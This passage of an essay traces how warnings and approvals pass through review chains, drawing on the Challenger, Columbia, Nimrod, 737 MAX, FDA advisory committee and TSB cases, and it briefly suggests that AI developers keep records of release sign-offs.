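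Niu says that the Australian system itself insulated the Cabinet from what was happening. But the royal commission that reported in 2023 described an important omission in a proposal that people had drafted before any computer sent out a demand. Government lawyers had advised that the method of calculating debts would need a change in the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it there, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

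Such cases are good evidence of how control moves. The investigators could trace a particular sentence, or its absence, from person to person, and the historians of the Marne could do the same, down to the word "cinders". But they did so because something had gone wrong. German headquarters sent out other officers with spoken instructions in 1914, and hardly anybody has studied the visits after which nothing much happened. Resignations are easier to count, since ministers resign in public. The political scientist S. E. Finer found in 1956 that only about twenty British ministers in a hundred years had resigned in the way Dugdale was supposed to have done. His count shows that such resignations were rare, but it doesn't measure how often officials had made the decision.

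To find out how often advisers settle the outcome, a researcher would have to examine a series of decisions, including routine ones, and compare what the staff knew, what they passed on and what the officer changed. Hardly any army or ministry has kept the records needed for this. An AI developer makes few enough major releases that it could keep such records for every one, starting with the full test report, the summary and the executive's reasons for signing.

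## What accident inquiries found about safety sign-off

Records of who approved what are better for aircraft and spacecraft than for ministries, because several people must sign for a craft before anyone may fly it. After a crash, investigators can collect the certificates and ask the people who signed them what they had read before signing.

### Challenger's four levels of review

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets. The very cold morning had stiffened the rings, which failed to seal one of the joints, and burning gas escaped through it.

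Before every launch NASA held reviews at four levels of management, which the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes:

1. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Morton Thiokol made the boosters.
2. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed the contractors' certificates. Lawrence Mulloy, of the Marshall Space Flight Center, managed the boosters.
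3. At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, received an endorsement for each part.
4. At Level I, Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

A Mission Management Team then handled any new problems, and met formally the day before launch.

NASA followed this procedure for Challenger. But engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings. Since 1982, NASA had classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could kill the crew. In 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which somebody had to resolve or waive before each launch. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and several inches of review papers for Challenger's flight contained no mention of the O-ring problem.

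### The telephone conference

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight, and engineers had found more soot past the seals after that flight than after any other. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

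George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked, roughly, whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Hardy's promise gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so anyone who wanted to launch needed the company to change its mind.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided, without the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launch. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly later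 testified that he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide.

Lund said he changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night he was trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. The engineers had tests and photographs but could not quantify the danger, and a flight at 75°F had also leaked some soot.

In 1989, three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, analysed all the earlier flights, including those with undamaged seals. They estimated that at 31°F the joints had at least a 13% chance of failing catastrophically. That is a terrible risk to take with seven lives. But if the true figure was near 13%, Challenger would probably have survived, and no commission would have investigated the discussions in Utah.

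Marshall's managers did not pass the warning on to the officials above them who approved launches. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that ships might arrive too late to recover the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered them a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. Early the next morning, he and his manager told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the launch approval chain, and he did not report the concern to anyone in it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known Thiokol objected.

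A separate warning did reach Aldrich, but it was too vague to stop him. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, a Rockwell executive told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The executive did not say what Rockwell wanted NASA to do, and Aldrich took the statement as a concern rather than a request not to launch.

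### Concealment or habit

The Rogers Commission largely blamed managers. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. NASA's history of the Marshall centre, *Power to Explore*, summarises the charge as failing to prevent a predictable accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the disaster. She argued that nobody had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers had not expected any damage to the O-rings. When they first found some, they investigated, concluded that the joint had a margin of safety, and accepted that amount of damage. Over several years, they accepted progressively worse damage through the same process. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that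 a group gradually comes to accept what it would once have taken as a sign of danger. No single step has to break a rule or seem reckless to the people taking it.

The Commission's evidence partly supports her. Its report describes the joint as a problem that managers first failed to recognise, then failed to fix and finally treated as an acceptable flight risk. Mulloy and his colleagues seem to have sincerely believed the margin was ample. Aldrich discovered afterwards that the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly-tracking system never alerted him. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night, which he had copied unchanged from a presentation in Washington, included the reasons for continuing to fly.

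The disagreement affects the remedy. Better reporting should fix the problem if managers hid a danger, but if Vaughan is right, Moore might have received every document, read the same reassuring analysis and launched anyway. The launch director and Lucas testified that fuller information would have changed their minds, but they said so after seven people had died. The six waivers fit both accounts, because nobody above Mulloy's level considered them and NASA had no system that forced anyone to.

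### Columbia and the photographs

The next shuttle disaster adds weight to Vaughan's account. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had hit shuttles on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem.

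Engineers had more than two weeks to investigate the damage and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. They made their requests through informal channels instead of through the Mission Management Team. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, tried to find out who needed the pictures but never reached those engineers, and NASA withdrew the request. The engineers took this as a refusal. They now could not get the photographs without evidence of danger, which they needed the photographs to find. Their analysis still contained large uncertainties, but another manager's summary for Ham's team omitted most of them. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* counts eight such missed opportunities during the flight.

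The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected NASA's safety organisation to be much stronger than the one the Rogers Commission had criticised. Instead, it found overconfident managers who deferred to layers of regulation rather than the fundamentals of safety. The report's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, also describes an informal chain of command that operated outside the organisation's rules. An engineer who wanted a photograph of the shuttle in orbit therefore could not have used a list of who had formal authority to find out whom to ask.

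The Board recommended an independent technical authority outside the shuttle programme, which would own the technical requirements and have to approve every exception to them. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint without its approval. Board member Stephen Turcotte told the journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board also recommended training the Mission Management Team with simulated emergencies that would require it to seek help from engineers in different organisations.

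Neither shuttle inquiry describes a case in which every reviewer simply failed to read the report. A British inquiry does.

### Nimrod: three signatures and an unread report

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire started, and that no automatic extinguisher covered it.

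The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out who was responsible. His *Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, known as the Nimrod Review, appeared in 2009 and concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

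The Ministry of Defence had a good chance to notice. From 2002 its regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for its intended use. The Nimrod's took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Three organisations took part:

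- BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases, in which it had to identify the hazards and assess them.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.
- The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the ministry that looked after the fleet, accepted BAE's work and had to deal with any risks that remained.

BAE's staff listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. When they handed over their work in 2004, they had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these hazards they had recommended only "further work". Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose at the handover meetings how much work was unfinished, and gave its customer the impression that the job was complete.

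QinetiQ was supposed to guard against this. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team had let a fairly junior person manage the task without adequate supervision. Its members also signed, without reading the reports carefully. The team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

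| | What it was supposed to add | What it had not done when it signed or handed over |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Knowledge of the design | Assess H73, or disclose how much was unfinished |
| QinetiQ | An independent check | Read any of BAE's reports |
| Project team | The customer's scrutiny, and acceptance of the remaining risk | Read the reports carefully, or properly appoint an independent auditor |

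The project team seems to have assumed that BAE had completed the analysis and that QinetiQ had checked it. QinetiQ had never clarified its own role, which made it easier to assume that any serious checking was someone else's job. People in all three organisations also believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and their agreement rested largely on this shared belief rather than on three independent judgements.

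At Tarn a summary obscured the warning, but every reader of BAE's reports could have found the open hazards. Only an expert can judge whether fuel can reach a hot duct, but the project team's leader could have counted the hazards marked "Open" in the report himself, without asking his adviser.

In November 2004, while the team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the team did not reconsider the rating of H73 in time.

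BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anybody could examine it, but British and American accident investigators both supported the main findings on the cause, and leaving the reports unread was a failure whatever ignited the fuel. It is less certain that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, because somebody would have had to recognise H73 and then persuade a stretched air force to spend money on it.

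### Naming people

Haddon-Cave named individuals, unlike the commission on the September 11 attacks. He singled out three people at BAE, two at QinetiQ and three in the project team. He also criticised two successive heads of military logistics, who had overseen years of reorganisation and a drive to cut costs by a fifth. Blackburn remarked at the time, in *A report that must inaugurate reform*, on how unusual it was to name individuals.

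Whom an inquiry names depends partly on the year its account begins. In the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave began his account of the ministry's decline in 1998, the year the ministry's own reviewers warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an ageing aircraft. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique, argues that he ignored earlier failings and treated the project team's leader unfairly.

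Air Commodore George Baber, the team's leader, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if his team had known in 2004 what it knew later. A BBC report of his evidence is preserved in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan*. His statement is probably true, but much of what the team didn't know was in reports it already had. Reliance on experts is a much weaker excuse for an officer when neither he nor the experts read the document.

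### Duty holders

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed changes including an independent Military Airworthiness Authority and a new system of duty holders. A duty holder is a named commander who is personally accountable for risks to life in the activities under their command.

The system has three levels of duty holder. A delivery duty holder, often the commander of an air station, is responsible for day-to-day flying. An operating duty holder is a more senior officer responsible for a larger group of aircraft, and the senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. Each must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a risk is still too high for a duty holder to accept, that officer must refer it upwards or stop the flying.

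For the Nimrod, this would have separated preparing the safety case from deciding to accept its conclusions. The project team that rated H73 "Tolerable" did not command the crews who flew with the risk. Under the new arrangement, a named commander of those crews would have had to accept that risk. The Military Aviation Authority's later manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator responsible for managing risk, on the grounds that the operator understands the system.

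A commander still can't accept a risk intelligently if it is buried in a document nobody reads. Haddon-Cave found that many safety cases existed to confirm what everyone already believed. Auditors tended to check how the document was produced rather than the document itself, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He therefore wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house and rename them "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that he also required them to be succinct and easy to understand.

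### The 737 MAX, and who does the regulator's work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it has long relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees were known as authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was answerable for its 2017 certification of the 737 MAX, which rested partly on the work of Boeing's own staff.

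The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow, and a faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but important parts of the FAA did not learn this in time to reassess it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings, killing 346 people.

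The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. On delegation, Business Jet Traveler reports the committee's finding that some authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. It also reports that in some cases a representative raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

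An international panel of aviation regulators reached a conclusion compatible with the House report's in 2019, which makes it less likely that the majority party's staff, who wrote the report, were looking for a political target. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another, so hardly anyone there could see what the whole system might do. It also raised concerns about undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

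The FAA's conduct after the first crash makes it hard to blame missing information alone. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but accepted the residual risk it had calculated, letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came within five months of the first.

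Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and the company later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Changes at Boeing since the crashes

In September 2020, *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (DeFazio and Larsen, 2020) presented a bill to reform certification, and Congress passed a similar law that December. The law kept the delegation system, but the FAA now has to approve the company employees who act for it, manufacturers have to disclose more about systems such as MCAS, and managers who interfere with those employees' work for the FAA can face a penalty.

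The law also set up an expert group to examine Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated powers. In February 2024 the group reported a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce on safety. Boeing had reorganised its representatives to give managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them, but the group found that managers could still do so. In January 2024 a door plug had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether Boeing's design reviews had improved, but it suggests that five years of intense scrutiny had not fixed the company's quality control.

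The FAA had also taken back a smaller power in 2019, when its own inspectors replaced Boeing in issuing the certificate that declares each finished MAX safe to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of this work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA an unusual chance to compare results, since each now certifies some of the aircraft from the same factory.

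### Flights that nobody investigated

These inquiries began with a failure, but the Challenger report also describes a launch that NASA stopped. The day before Challenger's last flight, the Mission Management Team cancelled the launch because of high crosswinds. Largely the same people, working under the same rules, stopped one launch and approved another within a day. The Commission's report covers the cancellation only because the next day's accident led to an inquiry.

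Investigators also know, after an accident, which warning mattered. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Mulloy's office handled many technical concerns that never reached Aldrich, and most of them presumably did no harm. A rule that sent them all to Aldrich would have made the O-ring concern hard to notice among the minor ones.

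The inquiries are much more reliable about whether someone read a report or passed on a warning. For example, Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ had signed without reading BAE's work did not depend on knowing about the fire.

### What happened after the remedies

There is little evidence on how well the remedies work, partly because disasters are rare. After Challenger, NASA strengthened its safety organisation and then flew 87 shuttle missions without losing an orbiter. Columbia was lost on the next flight, and the Board found that NASA's safety staff again lacked authority and independence. The long run of successes may have made these weaknesses harder to notice.

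NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without a loss. Flights may have become safer, but that record alone can't establish it. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at the same risk per flight it would have had about a 68% chance of completing another 22 safely. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of only 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch, and that the first shuttle to fly after Columbia shed another large piece of foam.

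For duty holders the evidence is mostly indirect. In April 2014 the RAF stopped flying the gliders it uses to train cadets because it could not show that they were airworthy. Most of the cadets then went without gliding for more than two years. The new system was supposed to lead to roughly this kind of decision, since commanders would no longer assume that an old aircraft was safe because it had flown for a long time. But nobody can say whether stopping the flights prevented an accident. The duty holders also had strong personal reasons to be cautious, and it was the cadets who lost their gliding as a result.

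In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery on its second flight since the Columbia disaster until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because he feared that a delay would put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor signed the flight certificate but noted their objections in writing. They chose not to appeal because the astronauts could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

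Scolese and O'Connor did not have the veto over this decision that the Columbia Board's proposal implied. But their clearly serious warning reached Griffin, who could act on it and had to override it under his own name. Discovery's safe landing doesn't prove that he judged the risk correctly. If foam had destroyed the shuttle, investigators could have started from the signed certificate, whereas the Rogers Commission had to reconstruct a telephone call from people who remembered it differently.

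## Medicines and banking: public advice and named managers

Griffin's override is a single case, so it can't show how often officials reject expert advice, or whether they are usually more or less cautious than their advisers. Drug regulation offers hundreds of cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and on difficult applications it can consult an outside advisory committee, which votes in public. Researchers can compare each vote with the agency's decision, including the many decisions that nobody had reason to investigate afterwards.

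Most committee members are doctors and scientists from outside the FDA, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. Their votes do not bind the agency, which also decides whether to consult them and writes the questions they answer.

### How often the FDA departs from the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 FDA advisory committee meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against its committees' advice 22% of the time. According to Stat News' *The FDA disagrees with its own expert panels how often* (2019), it was more restrictive than the committee in 75% of those cases and less restrictive in 25%. But it was less likely than its committees to make new safety changes.

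In MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), Ross said that only a divided vote predicted that the FDA would go against its committee's recommendation. Media attention and members' conflicts of interest did not predict this. The officer in Wong and colleagues' model also considers the margin of the vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with an FDA decision, and the agency had acted in line with 262 (88%) of them. When the agency and a committee disagreed, the agency was usually more lenient, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

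The main reason for the difference is how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues followed each product for one year, while Daval and colleagues also counted what had happened by November 2022. Their figures for new drugs show how much this matters:

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Approved after an unfavourable vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
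| Departures in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Departures in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its committees in 22 of the 30 cases where it departed from their advice, or 73%, almost the same share as in the earlier study. Many of those 22 drugs were only delayed. The FDA also approved some drugs years after committees had rejected them, perhaps on new evidence. The median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An official who approves a drug two years later, after a new trial, hasn't overridden anyone in the sense that Griffin did.

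In a few cases, the FDA did override its advisory committees. Committees wanted the agency to wait for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both without waiting. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports another study, by the consultancy 3D Communications, which counted six approvals against a negative vote from 2017 to 2022.

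High agreement does not show that the committees have real authority. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advice may persuade the FDA, the advisers may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. Temporary appointments give it some opportunity to do this. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions* examined 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021 and found that half of the voting members were temporary. Temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's decision in 87.5% of meetings and permanent members' in 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives little support to the suspicion that the FDA was packing its committees in those years.

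### Aducanumab

The best-known override concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed not to work. It then analysed more data and argued that one trial had succeeded at the higher dose, although the other had not.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten of the eleven members said no, and the eleventh was uncertain. They reached these views despite a largely favourable briefing document that the agency's staff had prepared jointly with Biogen, although an FDA statistician had written a strongly critical review.

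The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help patients. That judgment qualified the drug for accelerated approval, under which a company can sell a drug while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. But an FDA official had told the committee the previous November that the agency was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members had not voted on that argument, and the FDA did not reconvene them to consider it.

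Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said this might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The case led him to study the FDA's use of committees, and he co-wrote the 2023 paper with Daval. Readers may want to keep his involvement in mind when weighing the paper's criticisms of the agency, though anyone can check its counts against public records.

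In December 2022, after an 18-month investigation, two House committees called the approval process for aducanumab "rife with irregularities". They found that FDA staff and Biogen had been in contact at least 115 times in a year and that the agency had not properly recorded all the contacts. In 2025 the health department's inspector general also raised concerns about how the FDA had used accelerated approval for aducanumab and two other drugs.

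By then the drug had failed commercially. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued it in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Two later drugs that clear amyloid did modestly slow patients' decline, so the FDA's reasoning about amyloid had some basis. Researchers will probably never know whether aducanumab slows decline too.

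The advisers couldn't stop the approval, but their public vote made it much harder to defend. The vote was influential partly because doctors, hospitals and Medicare could read the committee's objections and still refuse the drug.

### Fewer votes, and an argument about who casts them

An advisory committee can influence a decision only if it is consulted. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The rate of agreement doesn't reveal this decline, because it would stay high if the FDA stopped consulting committees whenever it expected unwelcome advice. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* suggests that the agency avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation.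 That may be right, but counts of meetings can't establish a motive. The FDA may also have consulted committees less often because meetings take a lot of work, applications were easier, or it had more confidence in its own staff.

The decline continued in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven meetings that year and three decisions against the committee's vote. From 2020 to 2024, the FDA had gone against 16% of votes. Seven votes are too few to establish a change, since at the old rate three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time. The official then in charge of drug reviews also said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs, which he thought redundant, although he later seemed to back away from the idea.

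No FDA advisory committee met about a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. On that day, cancer specialists voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. A former FDA official who attended thought the panel had become fixated on whether the first drug helped patients live longer, which its trial was not designed to show. In the same article, Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, says that without meetings people lose the transcripts, which anybody who thinks the FDA got a decision wrong can often go back to and see why.

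In July 2026 an FDA panel considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) described the panel's membership several weeks before the meeting, after the FDA had posted the meeting materials. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) said they lacked substantive evidence of benefit and safety.

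This is close to the version of Tarn in which the executive chooses agreeable advisers and then relies on their advice. Nobody can be sure that a different panel would have voted differently. But a public vote can lend authority to a decision that officials already favour, and publishing the result does not prevent this. Publishing the names in advance was more useful, because reporters could tell readers about the members before the vote.

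An official who overrides an advisory committee's advice may have left by the time anyone asks about the decision, even though the committee's transcript remains on file. In December 2026 the FDA again had an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported that some analysts expected no permanent chief for the rest of the president's term.

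### Making bankers answer by name

British bank regulation, by contrast, starts with a named manager for each part of the business. After the financial crisis and a scandal in which traders manipulated interest rates, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards. In its final report in 2013, the commission said that top bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

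The commission criticised a lack of accountability more than a lack of care. It thought that executives had a reason not to look for problems, because they knew they would not be punished for what they couldn't see. The remedy was the Senior Managers Regime, which began on 7 March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. Each manager has a statement of the responsibilities he or she answers for, and the bank must keep a map showing how all the responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

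The law Parliament first passed required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they failed to take them. This is fairer to a careful manager who was unlucky, but it makes records of what each manager knew and did much more important.

In its 2020 evaluation of the regime, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, reported that about 95% of surveyed firms thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. The figure is still some evidence that managers noticed the change, but it does not measure whether they made better decisions.

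Enforcement figures are not much more informative. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but few had led to public penalties. Few fines might mean that the regime deters misconduct, or that regulators find cases hard to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer roles, with the first changes due in 2026. The proposals left named responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps in place.

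### TSB's go-live decision

One of the few completed cases concerns a decision much like a release. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run. Once TSB had moved its customers' data, going back would be almost impossible.

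The bank missed its first target date, in November 2017, and quickly fell behind on the second plan too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB sets out how it finally decided to go ahead in April 2018:

- On 10 April the board approved giving Lloyds formal notice two days later, which would end TSB's option of taking a copy of the old system instead.
- On 18 April the board considered a memo recommending the move and set up a sub-committee to authorise it.
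- On 19 April the sub-committee authorised a group of executives to start.
- On 20 April the executives started moving the data.
- On 22 April the sub-committee authorised them to finish.

It is hard to say which of these was the decision to go live. The vote on 18 April looks most like it, but the board had decided eight days earlier to give up its main alternative. By then, none of the executives had completed the written attestation that their part of the bank was ready. The board also wanted an assessment of whether there had been enough testing, and learned that it would come on 18 April. The board could still have postponed, since TSB had a back-up date in May.

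The memo for that meeting ran to 972 pages. It contained the executives' attestations and the opinions of the bank's risk and audit teams, which had carried out many reviews. Some of those reviews had a narrow scope or described the position only on a particular date. The regulator found no sign that anybody had specifically pointed out these limits to the board.

A more important omission concerned the new platform's two data centres, which were to run at once so that one could keep working if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but in the final weeks its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They agreed informally, kept no record and did not take the decision to the committee that was supposed to approve such changes, because they thought it was purely technical and carried no risk. The final test report, which arrived the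 afternoon before the board met, noted the missing joint test for the digital services, but the accompanying memo did not explicitly mention it.

After the move, TSB customers could not use the app or the website properly, partly because of errors in how the two data centres worked together. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some of them for weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB accepted that testing both centres might have revealed the problems beforehand.

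### The letter from SABIS

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank. Under his statement of responsibilities, he had to design and manage the move and answered for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) against him concerns what he did to satisfy himself that SABIS was ready.

On 5 April he received a letter from SABIS expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal nothing worrying. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and considered four of them critical. It had asked these four for written assurances of readiness only the day before it wrote the letter. Three had provided them, and the fourth did so on 10 April. All but one of the assurances came with caveats about unfinished work.

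Abarca did not ask for an updated letter after the tests finished, or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. Services that TSB had already moved to the new platform had suffered repeated problems, but he did not make sure that the bank reassessed SABIS. On 17 April he signed an attestation identical to the other executives' except for one extra paragraph, in which he said that SABIS was prepared and concluded, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

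The letter was in an electronic archive but not in the board's papers. The suppliers reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca, and he reassured the board in a paragraph that did not include the caveats. The regulator described the assurances as, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation, when the bank had needed facts about what SABIS and its suppliers had completed.

The PRA fined TSB Bank's former Chief Information Officer £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023), this was the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules that apply specifically to senior managers.

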